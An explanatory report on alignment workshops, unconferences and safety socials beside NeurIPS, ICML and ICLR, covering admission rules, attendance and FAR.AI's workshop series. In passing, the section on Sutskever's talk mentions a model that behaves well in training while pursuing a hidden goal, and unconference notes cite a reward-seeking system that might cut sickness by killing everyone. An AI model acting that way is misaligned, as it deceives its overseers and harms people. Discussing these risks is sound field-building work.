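# Invitation-only alignment workshops, unconferences and safety socials beside NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR

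## The official program of a machine learning conference and the events beside it

The three largest conferences in machine learning are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Each meets once a year for about a week, usually in a different city. In the days around these conferences, researchers in AI safety hold their own gatherings. Their field aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems through accident, misuse or loss of control. The nonprofit FAR.AI runs a series of invitation-only Alignment Workshops, named for the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Other organizers run unconferences, where participants propose and lead the sessions, or host informal evening meetings known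 as socials.

### Three conferences and their size

NeurIPS began in 1987. Authors present peer-reviewed papers in talks and poster sessions, and the week also includes tutorials, an industry exhibition and workshops on single themes. Attendance was 1,354 in 2010, 8,008 in 2017 and about 24,500 in San Diego in 2025, with another 463 people in Mexico City, according to the conference's fact sheet (NeurIPS, 2025). *2026 Conference* (NeurIPS, 2026) lists Sydney as the main site for 2026, from 6 to 12 December, and Atlanta and Paris as satellites.

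ICML grew more abruptly. Its 2025 meeting in Vancouver drew more than 8,000 people. On the opening day of the 2026 meeting in Seoul, ICML (2026) reported 20,456 people in person and 2,333 online, and general registration had sold out for the first time. ICLR is the youngest and smallest of the three. ICLR (2026) counted 9,954 participants from 80 countries, 7,054 of them in person. The 2025 meeting in Singapore had 11,137. All these figures come from the conferences, and some combine online and in-person attendance, so they are better for showing the trend than for exact comparison.

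A conference is a convenient time to hold another meeting because employers have already paid for most guests' flights, and people who work on different continents are in the same city for a few days. Companies and investors also hold events that week. Luma (2025), an event-listing site, had a calendar of NeurIPS meetups hosted by companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks. There were enough events that the venture fund E14 Fund compiled a *NeurIPS 2025 Events Database* (2025), which visitors could filter by organizer, date or location.

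FAR.AI usually holds its Alignment Workshop in cities that host the conferences. Its *Past Events* page lists earlier workshops in San Diego, Singapore, Vienna, New Orleans, San Francisco and London, and the first four cities have each hosted one of the three conferences since 2022. The 2026 workshop took place in Seoul on 6 July, ICML's tutorial day. FAR.AI's own account, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), reports nearly 200 attendees, about 1% of ICML's attendance.

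### How a workshop gets onto the program

The official program is everything that a conference's committees accept and schedule. Most of its workshops begin as proposals from researchers outside those committees. At NeurIPS, the workshop chairs set out the 2026 rules in *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026). A workshop lasts seven to nine hours on a single day. To propose one, a team writes up to three pages on its topic, speakers and expected audience, and up to two on itself. Reviewers assess the proposal in writing against published criteria, including the importance of the topic, the room for discussion and the diversity of organizers and speakers. The chairs then decide by consensus rather than simply adding up the scores.

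Most workshop proposals are rejected. For 2026, NeurIPS accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals, a little over a fifth (NeurIPS, 2026). It recruited 353 reviewers, inviting mostly people from lists of past years' top reviewers, and assigned at least two to each proposal. ICLR accepted 40 of 122. Araujo, Dieng and colleagues (2025) note in *Guidance for ICLR 2026 Workshop Proposals* that the number of rooms at the venue limits how many workshops can be accepted.

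Much of the NeurIPS workshop guidance is meant to prevent conflicts of interest. Zamzmi and colleagues bar workshop chairs from organizing any workshop or giving an invited talk at one. Reviewers may not judge a proposal if they share an employer with one of its organizers, and a large corporation counts as a single employer worldwide. Organizers may not give talks at their own workshop, and their doctoral students and postdocs may not submit papers to it. Nobody may appear on more than two proposals. The chairs also urge teams to look "beyond their immediate circle" when recruiting.

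Workshop papers get a separate, lighter review. The workshop organizers, not the conference, find the reviewers, and Zamzmi and colleagues ask them to find enough to give every paper three reviews. Accepted papers do not appear in the conference proceedings. Invited talks get no comparable check, since the people who assess a workshop proposal see a list of speakers but not what they will say.

In its call for 2026 workshops, ICML gave "AI Safety" as an example of a topic that interests many people but will probably not distinguish a proposal from its rivals, and suggested "Uncertainty Representation under Distribution Shifts" as a better one. ICML also warned that a first or second edition of a workshop has better prospects than a long-running series, whereas NeurIPS and ICLR say they neither favor nor penalize a series. Workshops on narrower safety topics do get accepted. The NeurIPS list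 for 2026 includes workshops on the safety and security of AI agents, on verifying agents and on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. But only two of the 102 titles contain the word "safety", and one of those is about children. A group that wants to bring the same people together every year to discuss AI safety in general therefore cannot count on an official room, which is a plausible motive for renting a private one.

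### Socials, and the badge that admits to them

An official social is easier to propose. NeurIPS (2026) accepts a one-page application from registered attendees if at least two organizers from different institutions support it, and a small committee under the social chair selects the events. Each event should appeal to at least 150 to 200 people. NeurIPS discourages commercial proposals, prohibits a political agenda, and provides a room from 7 to 9 p.m. The theme doesn't have to be technical; ICML's *Call for Socials and Mentoring Forums* (2026) lists AI safety as an example, alongside book clubs and quiz nights. ICML may accept several similar proposals on the condition that their organizers merge them. ICLR (2026) has similar terms, with two leads per social and sessions of about 90 minutes.

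Nobody selects guests individually for these socials and workshops. ICML (2026) told attendees that its twelve socials in Seoul had no sign-up or waiting list, but visitors needed tutorial registration for Monday's socials and main conference registration for those on Wednesday and Thursday. Workshops also require registration, which is easier to get at ICML because it has a separate cap. That cap was not yet close to being reached when the main conference was almost full.

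Access therefore depends mainly on having a conference badge, which has become hard to get. ICML (2026) capped in-person registration just below the legal limit of the Seoul venue and reserved places for authors, sponsors and workshop organizers. For its 2026 meeting, NeurIPS (2026) guarantees one place per accepted paper, for a single designated author, and one per accepted workshop contribution. Co-authors compete with the general public for the remaining places, which are first come, first served. Once those are gone, they can join a waiting list whose order is partly random. Organizing a social helps little. According to the NeurIPS call for socials, they include no free registrations, although the registration notice lists socials among the tracks that will receive a fixed number of them.

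All this favors people who already publish in machine learning. A lawyer or civil servant who works on AI risk but has no paper at the conference has to compete for a public ticket before they can attend an official social, even though the social itself is open. Institutional ties can also matter. In 2026 NeurIPS linked its author handbook to a US sanctions tool that covered more restrictions than the conference had to follow, and it apologized and replaced the link after researchers objected.

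### Events outside the program

A side event is held outside the official program, at a time and place convenient for conference visitors. The hosts do not need a committee's approval. They find the room, set the price if there is one, and decide who can attend and what guests may repeat afterwards. ICML (2026) stated on its website that it had no official satellite meetings and that it neither organized nor endorsed any event billed as an "ICML satellite" unless the site listed it. NeurIPS uses "satellite" for its official sites in Atlanta and Paris, which can cause confusion.

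Conferences could draw the line between official and unofficial events differently. The organizers of FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, endorse socials outside official hours, such as meals or walks. They ask that these be open to the whole community, and the conference's social chairs run the sign-up when space is short (FAccT, 2026).

Side events set their own rules, which vary considerably. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT hosted a safety forum in Seoul during ICML week. According to its listing, *Seoul Forum on AI Safety & Security (SFASS)* (2026), visitors did not need ICML registration but had to apply and wait for approval. FAR.AI is more selective. Anyone may fill in the *FAR.AI Events Expression of Interest Form*, but according to the form, the programs are invite-only and people should not expect a reply. FAR.AI's Seoul workshop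 was off the record by default, according to its event page, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), so guests may not report what someone said there unless the speaker agrees.

The table sorts the five formats. For the three private ones it shows what the hosts are free to decide, and individual events vary.

| Format | Who admits people | Conference badge needed? | Who sets the agenda | Are talks reviewed or recorded? |
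|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official workshop | The conference, through registration | Yes | The organizers, within a proposal that the conference accepted | Reviewers assess contributed papers but not invited talks; ICML supports streaming and recording |
| Official social | The conference, through registration | Yes | The lead organizers, within a proposal that the conference accepted | No paper review; the calls for socials do not ask for recordings |
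| Private social | The host | Only if the host asks for one | The host, if there is an agenda | Normally neither |
| Unconference | The organizers | Only if the organizers ask for one | The participants, who propose and lead sessions | No review in advance; recording is up to the organizers and session leads |
| Invited workshop | The organizers, person by person | Only if the organizers ask for one | The organizers, who choose the speakers | The organizers vet speakers by choosing them; the Alignment Workshop is off the record by default |

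Official socials on safety are hard to classify in this scheme. One of the eight socials that NeurIPS (2025) accepted for San Diego was an "Agents Safety Panel", which the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, ran with the UK government's AI Security Institute. It offered half an hour of panel discussion, a few questions, and then drinks and conversation. The safety organizations chose the subject and hosted the evening, while NeurIPS controlled admission and any registered attendee could come. The social therefore belongs with the official program in terms of access, but it has more in common with the private events as field-building, meaning work to increase the number, skill or cooperation of researchers in a field.

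### What would count as widening

Supporters and critics of invitation-only events disagree about what selection does to a young field. A senior professor who has never worked on AI safety, and perhaps doubts that it is a serious subject, may ignore an open event but accept a personal invitation to a small one. With no recording, the professor and a researcher from an AI company may both speak more frankly than they would on a stage. But the people who write the invitations are already in the field, and the same guest list may also favor people they know or agree with, which would make the newcomers resemble the existing members.

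Attendance figures cannot settle this. An event that goes from 100 guests to 200 by inviting more colleagues from the same few laboratories has grown without widening anything. Widening means newcomers of a kind that an outsider could count from a guest list:

- new people, who had not been to a safety event before (and, as a stricter test, who go on to do safety research afterwards);
- new institutions, meaning universities, companies or agencies with nobody at earlier editions;
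- new countries, going by where people work;
- new disciplines, such as law, economics or computer security, in place of yet more machine learning.

The host conference is a fair baseline for the counts by country. About 24% of ICLR's 2026 participants, including those online, came from the United States and 18% from China, so a safety event in the same week with almost exclusively American guests would be less international than the conference. For the counts by discipline, earlier editions of the same event are a better baseline, because nearly everyone at ICLR works on machine learning and even a slightly mixed event would look diverse by comparison.

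Zamzmi and colleagues require every proposal for an official workshop to describe the demographic diversity of its organizers and speakers. Proposals for returning workshops must also state how many papers the workshop received, how many it accepted and how many people attended. Hosts of private events don't have to report these figures to anyone.

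## The case for invited workshops

Organizers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, the University of Cambridge and New York University held the first Alignment Workshop in San Francisco on 27 and 28 February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They gathered 80 people, hoping to bring together two groups of researchers who had mostly ignored each other. FAR.AI's event page, *San Francisco Alignment Workshop*, counts the guests among the world's leading machine learning researchers. FAR.AI became the host with the second workshop, and the series had reached its eighth by July 2026.

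### Two fields with little contact

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the fullest public explanation of the workshop's purpose when he opened the San Francisco meeting. In *Opening Remarks* (Sutskever, 2023), he said the workshop was intended to expose mainstream machine learning researchers to ideas from alignment. He said the two fields were asking related questions but had almost never interacted until recently.

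Sutskever blamed history for this. The early alignment thinkers asked what would happen if a machine could do research and engineering by itself, regardless of what existing computers could do. Machine learning's founders in the 1940s and 1950s were equally bold, but they wrongly expected human-level AI within a few years. During the "AI winter" that followed, computers were too slow for neural networks to do much, and researchers learned to prize small gains and distrust large predictions. People who had struggled to make a program recognize tiny images of digits could not take questions about superintelligence seriously. Sutskever thought this attitude was sound in the 1990s but out of date by the late 2010s. He compared it to the "failure of imagination" in Arthur C. Clarke's *Profiles of the Future*, where experts confidently call atomic energy and spaceflight impossible shortly before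 both arrive.

Sutskever's remedy was to teach the basics of what the alignment problems are and why they are hard. He gave a short lesson himself on the main ways of training an AI system. In supervised learning, a network imitates labels written by people, so its designers have a good idea of what it will learn. They have less insight into a model trained on a large part of the internet. Such models make things up, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot had recently shown users a personality, "Sydney", that its makers had not planned. In reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results, the system can also find solutions that people do not foresee and may not understand. Sutskever left until last the speculative case of a system that behaves well in training while having a different goal. A skeptical listener could accept the early steps without believing any forecast about superintelligence.

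Richard Ngo, then also at OpenAI, opened the second workshop, in New Orleans in December 2023. In *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (Tan, 2024), FAR.AI's ChengCheng Tan summarized his goals in one sentence as bridging diverse approaches to AI risk and focusing on concrete research directions. FAR.AI's event page, *New Orleans Alignment Workshop*, does not list Ngo's remarks among the sessions, so this account relies on Tan's paraphrase.

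Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's co-founder and chief executive, explained at the same workshop which directions the organizers had in mind. According to his talk, *AGI Safety* (Gleave, 2023), they had built the program around four:

- oversight, or how to specify to an AI system what good behavior is;
- robustness, which means that the system still behaves well when inputs are unfamiliar or someone is trying to trick it;
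- interpretability, which helps researchers to understand why a model fails;
- governance, by which he meant technical safety standards and ways to make sure developers follow them.

Gleave's longest example came from his own group's research. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, has a blind spot for stones arranged in a loop, and one of his colleagues had learned to use this to beat it. An automated opponent exploiting the same weakness won 72% of its games even when KataGo searched through 10 million positions per move. Machine learning researchers could judge this result by their usual standards, whatever they thought about the long-term risks.

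The workshops were also meant to help alignment researchers learn from the wider machine learning field. At the Vienna workshop in July 2024, Nicholas Carlini, a specialist in attacks on machine learning systems, warned them that his own field had produced thousands of papers in a decade and made little progress. He urged them to choose their problems and evaluation methods more carefully (Tan, 2024). Alignment researchers talking only to each other might not have heard this warning.

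It is less clear that the workshops settle on directions. The organizers chose the four themes for New Orleans before the guests arrived, and FAR.AI acknowledges in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* that the day had no single conclusion. Some of FAR.AI's other private meetings ended with a joint text. Gleave told the New Orleans audience that almost all the academics at the International Dialogue on AI Safety, which FAR.AI had helped to host a couple of months earlier, had signed a call for coordinated action. A specialized workshop in Berkeley in April 2024 led to a position paper on AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, according to *Past Events*. The Alignment Workshop, by contrast, is closer to a small conference, where attendees may change what they work on but are not expected to agree.

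### The argument has shifted since 2023

Tan calls the New Orleans workshop "a catalyst that brought AI alignment into the mainstream", but Gleave's talk there suggests that much of this shift had already happened. He said that AI researchers used to risk being dismissed if they brought up artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people across most tasks, but that by then some of the world's most powerful companies were trying to build it. He also mentioned the release of GPT-4 two weeks after the San Francisco workshop, and the Center for AI Safety's public statement that compared the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The workshops may have helped too, but nobody can separate their effect from that of such large causes in the same year.

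This weakens one of the original reasons for the series. An introduction to the basics was valuable in February 2023, when many senior researchers had never heard the arguments in person. Three years later, far fewer can have missed them. FAR.AI has also changed how it describes the series. Older event pages give the audience as "top machine learning researchers and practitioners from industry, academia, and government". The Seoul event page, *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, adds policy experts, covers societal as well as technical risks, and includes finding promising directions for "research and coordination" among the goals.

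A workshop for coordination needs different guests from a workshop for persuasion. A professor who has never thought about alignment is an ideal person to persuade, but has little to coordinate. Coordination needs people who run safety teams, write standards or work for regulators, many of whom already belong to the safety community. FAR.AI has not said how it weighs the two aims when it chooses guests.

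### Eight workshops

After New Orleans and Vienna, FAR.AI held a workshop in Santa Cruz, California, in October 2024. Guests followed several parallel tracks by day, and the evening sessions included a post-mortem on SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the governor had vetoed the month before, according to *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024). The first workshop in Asia took place in Singapore, and *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) lists more than 40 presentations in one day. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) describes the largest workshop so far. Government had a bigger part in the London workshop in March 2026, where two officials from the European Union's AI Office explained how the EU was implementing its code of practice for AI companies, according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026).

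| Date | Place | Conference nearby | Length | Attendance, as FAR.AI reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27–28 February 2023 | San Francisco | None | 2 days | 80 |
| 10–11 December 2023 | New Orleans | NeurIPS | 2 days | 149 |
| 21 July 2024 | Vienna | ICML | 1 day | 129 |
| 24–25 October 2024 | Santa Cruz | None | 2 days | 160 |
| 23 April 2025 | Singapore | ICLR | 1 day | Over 150 |
| 1–2 December 2025 | San Diego | NeurIPS | 2 days | Over 300 |
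| 2–3 March 2026 | London | None | 2 days | More than 200 |
| 6 July 2026 | Seoul | ICML | 1 day | Nearly 200 |

These figures add up to roughly 1,370 attendances. The number of different people is certainly lower, since several speakers appear at three or more workshops. The series has clearly grown, but FAR.AI's accounts do not say how many guests were new each time, so the table can't show whether it is reaching a wider group of people.

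### A day at the workshop

The San Diego workshop is the fullest example of the format. Gleave opened the first day with a survey of the past year in AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the best-known scientists warning about AI, then gave a keynote on "Scientist AI", his program for building systems that predict without pursuing goals. Seven longer talks and nine lightning talks followed. The second day began with an on-stage conversation between the law scholar Gillian Hadfield and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI. Then there was a panel of the main funders of alignment research, more talks, and a final joint session with safety staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

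Each format serves a different purpose. A keynote gives everyone something in common to discuss. Lightning talks, which lasted five minutes each in Singapore, are too short to prove much, but the audience learns who works on what. At office hours, guests can ask questions that did not fit into the session. Gleave and the researcher Owain Evans held office hours right after a session in New Orleans. FAR.AI also scheduled breakout discussions and time for one-on-one conversations in San Diego, according to its event page, *San Diego Alignment Workshop*.

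Some of these meetings probably start online. FAR.AI's rules on the event page *London Alignment Workshop* cover communication on "event platforms" as well as at the venue, and require journalists to identify themselves in their platform profiles. These platforms usually let guests look one another up and book a short meeting.

The talks also introduce attendees to each other, which a recorded lecture can't do even if it conveys the same research. In New Orleans, Gleave repeatedly interrupted his overview to point out people in the audience. He suggested that listeners talk to Max Tegmark about the news site he founded, which separates facts from political opinion, to Alex Turner about why AI systems might seek power, and to Adrià Garriga-Alonso about new interpretability methods. Gleave finished by announcing that FAR.AI was hiring and asking for referrals.

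Evidence that the format works is mostly anecdotal. In a testimonial on FAR.AI's events pages, Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, calls the workshop the most productive academic event "per unit of time" he has attended. Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, calls it her "go-to event". Both have a stake in the workshop, since Knox sat on the program committee for Vienna and Dragan on the one for Santa Cruz. Their praise is believable, but testimony from a skeptical professor who came once and did not return would be better evidence.

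### Vienna's three circles

In Vienna, FAR.AI followed its private workshop with events that more people could attend. At the workshop, on Sunday 21 July 2024, 129 participants heard 11 invited speakers and a dozen lightning talks. Around 250 researchers came to the Open Social afterwards. On Monday, nearly 100 people joined a more informal unconference with 18 lightning talks and five sessions.

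This arrangement partly addresses the complaint that invited workshops shut people out. Someone without an invitation could meet the workshop's speakers on Sunday evening, then present their own work the next day. The organizers kept the workshop small and selective, as they wanted, and still offered something to others in town for ICML.

Even if all 129 workshop participants went to the social, about 120 people there had not been in the workshop. Some participants must have missed it, so the true number was probably higher. The unconference allows no similar estimate, because workshop participants could have filled all of its nearly 100 places.

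The New Orleans events had reached still more people. The workshop drew 149 participants and the evening social over 500, so at least 350 people at the social had not attended the workshop. They met the community over drinks but missed the two days of talks. A doctoral student might find a supervisor or a job in one evening, but might equally spend it with friends from their own university. Tan gives only the total attendance, which doesn't show how often either happened.

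FAR.AI's accounts of its Singapore, San Diego and Seoul workshops don't mention it holding an open social or unconference, though it may have held some that the accounts left out. Vienna is the only edition for which FAR.AI has published figures for the workshop, the unconference and the open social.

### Reasons the organizers have not given

Ngo's stated goals, Gleave's talk and FAR.AI's description of the series don't explain why the organizers selected each guest or why they held the workshop outside the official program. There is no known public statement on these choices from the New Orleans workshop's funder or from David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who spoke in New Orleans and joined a panel in Vienna. The reasons below are therefore inferences from the workshop's aims and the conferences' rules.

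Sutskever wanted to reach skeptics, who may accept a personal invitation but ignore an open event. But this explains only why organizers would invite some guests, since they could have kept 60 places for skeptical professors and given the other 20 to whoever applied first.

To justify selecting everyone, the organizers need a further argument about the mix of attendees. If students and enthusiasts outnumber the senior skeptics, the skeptics may spend the day hearing from people they consider unqualified, and not come back. This is plausible but hard for outsiders to test.

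A small workshop also makes it easier to meet people. A guest who had proper conversations with 15 people over two days would have met almost a fifth of the other guests in San Francisco, but about one in twenty in San Diego. This benefit depends on the number of guests, which a lottery could limit just as well as invitations. It has also shrunk as the workshop has grown to two or three times its original size.

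The decision to stay off the official program probably followed from the decision to select guests, because the hosts of an official workshop cannot choose its audience. Other conference rules would also have got in the way:

- The Alignment Workshops beside NeurIPS both lasted two days, one more than an official workshop.
- In San Diego three of the five members of the program committee gave research talks. If NeurIPS counted committee members as organizers, FAR.AI would have had to change either the committee or the program to satisfy the 2026 rule against organizers' talks.
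- NeurIPS puts its workshops at the end of the week, and the Alignment Workshop takes place before the conference or as it begins. People who meet on the first day can continue the conversation for the rest of the week.
- Approval is uncertain and comes fairly late. NeurIPS announced its 2026 workshops on 10 August, four months before they were due to take place, and it considered the balance between research areas as well as reviewers' opinions. Busy speakers may want an earlier and firmer date.

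None of these four alone would have ruled out an official workshop. FAR.AI could have shortened the program, found other speakers and applied every year, as many academic groups do, but it could not have changed who controls admission.

### What a conference nearby adds

Three of the eight workshops were not held beside a conference, and a rough comparison suggests that workshops can fill the room without one. Of these, Santa Cruz had 160 guests, more than Vienna three months earlier and about as many as Singapore six months later. London, also held on its own, had slightly more than Seoul.

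The comparison unfairly favors the independent workshops because FAR.AI held them where many safety researchers already live. In London, 12 of the 34 speakers named in FAR.AI's account came from Google DeepMind or the UK's AI Security Institute, which both have their main offices there. The San Francisco Bay Area is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and FAR.AI. An independent workshop in a city with no such cluster would be a fairer test, but FAR.AI hasn't held one.

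The series has reached new places by following the conferences. Without ICLR and ICML, FAR.AI would have had less reason to choose Singapore or Seoul, and many American and European guests would have had less reason to fly there. The location also seems to have affected the program. Both members FAR.AI lists for the Seoul program committee work in Asia, at KAIST in South Korea and Fudan University in China. Speakers included researchers from Alibaba, Fudan and Tsinghua University, and the panel on global perspectives had a seat for South Korea's AI safety institute. Researchers who might not get a visa or a travel budget for California could attend a workshop closer to home.

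The large open socials also depend on a conference. More than 500 people came to an evening event in New Orleans because thousands of machine learning researchers were in the city that week. FAR.AI reports no similar event in Santa Cruz or London, where the evenings and corridor conversations included only invited guests and no conference had brought other researchers to town.

The drawback of holding a workshop beside a conference is that it can be shorter. All three independent workshops lasted two days, as did those beside NeurIPS in New Orleans and San Diego, but the ones beside ICML and ICLR lasted only one. Guests who are about to spend a week at a conference may not want to add two more days, and hotel rooms are expensive when thousands of visitors need them. Co-location seems to bring in more people from outside the community but give the invited guests less time together. That looks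 like a good trade for a series that began as an introduction for outsiders, though a group trying to work out a technical standard might prefer the two quiet days in Santa Cruz.

### Workshops on life after AGI

Other organizers have used the same model for subjects that fit even less well into a machine learning conference. The Post-AGI workshops cover what could happen to politics, work and culture if AI surpasses human abilities and people keep it under control. The first took place on 14 July 2025, in the week of ICML. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, organized it with Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit (Schaeffer, 2025, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*). Although Schaeffer's title places the workshop at ICML, it had its own admission. The announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, directed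 readers to an expression-of-interest form.

Duvenaud has explained his choice of guests more clearly than FAR.AI has. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, he argues that no one has yet proposed a plausible future in which AGI exists and human interests are still respected. He therefore wants to gather people from different disciplines, find out where they disagree and begin to build a new field. The institute, which is part of his university and supported the workshop, calls the guests a "highly curated mix" from academia, industry, government and philanthropy.

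One exchange from the day shows why the mix mattered. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist, argued from history that technological competition can push states to treat their own citizens worse. In the next talk, Liam Patell of GovAI, an AI policy research organization, replied with a model from evolutionary game theory. He argued that if only two states compete, there can be a stable outcome in which citizens keep their welfare. An audience of only machine learning researchers would have had trouble judging either the history or the model's political assumptions.

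The second workshop was in San Diego on 3 December 2025 and overlapped with NeurIPS. It was free but invite-only, and people had to apply beforehand. Guests did not need to register for NeurIPS, so economists and political scientists did not have to compete for scarce conference badges. The workshop was easier to attend than NeurIPS for people from outside machine learning, if the organizers accepted their application.

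The third workshop, at Lighthaven in Berkeley in May 2026, took place away from the three conferences and lasted two days instead of one. This matches the pattern in FAR.AI's series, though with only three events it may be a coincidence.

Duvenaud had hoped that his workshop would make more people realize there is no plan for the world after AGI. In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* (Duvenaud, 2025), he worries that it might instead give the impression that experts are calmly handling the situation. A carefully chosen guest list makes that impression more likely, because it lends authority to a discussion that Duvenaud considers undeveloped.

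The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial uses of new technology, also advertised a workshop in Seoul on how to share the benefits of powerful AI. Its *After AGI* describes the workshop as a "satellite event at ICML 2026", but ICML said that it had no official satellite meetings that year.

### No Alignment Workshop listed for December 2026

On 23 November 2026, two weeks before NeurIPS, FAR.AI's *Events* page listed no Alignment Workshop beside the conference. The only upcoming events it listed were two policy conferences, in Brussels on 4 February 2027 and in Washington on 15 and 16 April. FAR.AI had said that its next event after Seoul would be a research workshop in Cambridge, run jointly with the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative.

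FAR.AI held an Alignment Workshop beside five of the nine NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR meetings between December 2023 and July 2026, so a missing workshop is not unusual. It held none beside NeurIPS in 2024, when the Santa Cruz workshop took place about six weeks before the conference.

FAR.AI has given no reason for the gap this time, but the geography of the conference may have played a part. The three NeurIPS 2026 sites are all open from 9 to 12 December, with 48 official workshops in Sydney, 28 in Paris and 26 in Atlanta. A host can no longer count on finding most of the people it wants in one city. It would have to choose a site and either lose the guests at the other two or pay for their flights. Smaller groups can adapt more easily, since a dinner or evening social needs only a few dozen people in the same place.

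## The case for unconferences and open socials

Some organizers believe newcomers join a field by talking to the people in it, so they screen participants lightly and let them choose the topics, or just provide a room and drinks for an evening. None is known to have published a full argument against invited workshops, so the available sources for their reasons are announcements, grant notes and their own accounts of past events.

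The two approaches share some supporters. David Krueger, who spoke at the New Orleans Alignment Workshop, also helped run open socials at NeurIPS and ICLR, and FAR.AI held its own unconference in Vienna. Organizers can support both formats and still disagree about which brings in more newcomers.

### A safety session at OpenAI in 2016

An early example covered machine learning in general. In October 2016 Ian Goodfellow, then a researcher at OpenAI, brought people to its new office for a "self-organizing conference". *OpenAI Unconference on Machine Learning* (Krakovna, 2016) describes a schedule of mostly two-hour blocks on broad topics such as reinforcement learning, with volunteers as moderators. Participants could bring current ideas as well as finished work.

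Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, moderated one block, on AI safety, with Nate Soares and Jelena Luketina. It turned into a broad introductory question-and-answer session. One question was how an AI system's objective could include values that represent all of humanity. The moderators answered that designers first have to get the system's values into the small range compatible with human life at all, and then average fairly within that range. People tend to think about how much human values differ, so they underestimate the first problem and overestimate the second.

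The group also discussed whether designers could list what a system may or may not do. With a list of forbidden actions, the system may find a harmful shortcut that nobody thought to forbid. A list of permitted actions rules out creative solutions, such as the 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol.

Several topics came from the visitors' own research. Been Kim, who works on interpretability, brought up new European rules on a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions. Someone suggested testing an explanation by whether it helps a person predict what the model will do next, but that test could penalize a system for finding better solutions than people would. Goodfellow raised adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a model misclassify them with high confidence.

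Sutskever's lesson at the first Alignment Workshop, six years later, covered similarly basic material, but he chose the order and spoke from a stage. In 2016 the audience's questions set the order. The best argument for that format is probably that people could approach safety through a problem they already understood, so a skeptic could join a discussion of AI safety by explaining why adversarial examples are hard to fix.

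Krakovna preferred the sessions on neuroscience and transfer learning to the crowded popular ones. The sessions she preferred had smaller groups, and their moderators wrote the main points on a whiteboard. Overall, she had more interesting conversations than at other conferences but also more "auditory overload".

### How participants choose the subjects

Goodfellow's conference continued, and in 2018 he organized it in Toronto with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Google's university relations team. It took place on 30 November and 1 December, just before NeurIPS in Montreal. Atay, Khetarpal and colleagues (2019) explain in *Self-Organizing Conference on Machine Learning 2018* that participants nominated the topics and several hour-long sessions ran at the same time. The first day had 16 sessions. Five people came to the one on autonomous vehicles and more than 40 to the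 one on adversarial examples.

Safety questions came up in sessions on other subjects. The 35 people discussing real-world uses of reinforcement learning worried that such systems might not do what their designers wanted. One example in their notes was a system that reduces sickness by killing everyone. The small group on autonomous vehicles called value alignment an open question. Some of these participants might never have signed up for a meeting on AI safety.

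A safety unconference in Melbourne in September 2023 shows in more detail how attendees can plan a program on the day. It took place beside an effective altruism conference, not a machine learning one, but its organizers, including Jo Small and Alexander Saeri, published an unusually full retrospective, *What we learned from running an Australian AI safety unconference*. About 60 people registered and 41 came. They spent the first hour and a half meeting each other, eating lunch and proposing sessions. They then grouped similar ideas and voted, with three votes each. The organizers dropped any idea with no votes or nobody to lead it. The sessions filled the remaining three and a half hours in four rooms, and people could move freely between them.

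An unusual topic therefore needed only one vote and a willing leader, a much lower bar than getting past a program committee. The organizers argue that this can bring up discussions that planned programs leave out. They hoped to develop one topic, how people in AI safety and AI ethics could form a coalition, into a separate event. The announcement, *AI Safety Unconference*, also argued that letting participants drive the agenda would make the sessions fit their interests and expertise.

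People who choose the subjects may still not like the result. In a survey with 20 responses, participants rated their likelihood of recommending the event at 7.75 out of 10 on average, and some wanted more structure and more expert facilitation. The organizers concluded that they had not explained the format clearly or persuasively enough. They may be right, but some participants may have understood the format and still preferred a prepared program.

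### The AI Safety Unconferences beside NeurIPS

Orpheus Lummis and Vaughn DiMarco planned the first AI Safety Unconference for the last day of NeurIPS 2018. They wanted to help AI researchers "with and without safety backgrounds" network and do research on alignment, according to *November 2018* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2018), a note by a fund that makes grants for work on humanity's long-term prospects. The plan thus included both groups more than four years before the first Alignment Workshop.

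The fund gave them the full 6,000 Canadian dollars they had asked for (about 4,500 US dollars), the smallest of the five grants in that round. It based its decision on direct contact with some of the organizers and on the quality of the established alignment organizations taking part. The note does not describe how the organizers would find researchers without a safety background. The fund made the grant about a week before the event, on the condition that it went ahead, because the organizers had not yet made a final decision to hold it.

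They did go ahead, and a second unconference followed beside NeurIPS in 2019. Adam Gleave, who later co-founded FAR.AI, attended at least one of these early events. He particularly enjoyed the small discussion groups, which he said had exposed him to new perspectives, so his later decision to run invited workshops did not come from a bad experience with unconferences.

For NeurIPS 2022 in New Orleans, Lummis and Mauricio H. Luduena planned an unconference on Monday 28 November, from 9:00 to 16:00, near the convention center. They organized it in partnership with the Center for AI Safety, and an individual donor, Nisan Stiennon, paid for it. The agenda left most of the day for conversation:

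| Time | Activity |
|---|---|
| 9:00–9:30 | Opening and breakfast |
| 9:30–12:00 | Facilitated discussions and one-to-one meetings |
| 12:00–13:30 | Lightning talks over lunch |
| 13:30–15:30 | Facilitated discussions and one-to-one meetings |
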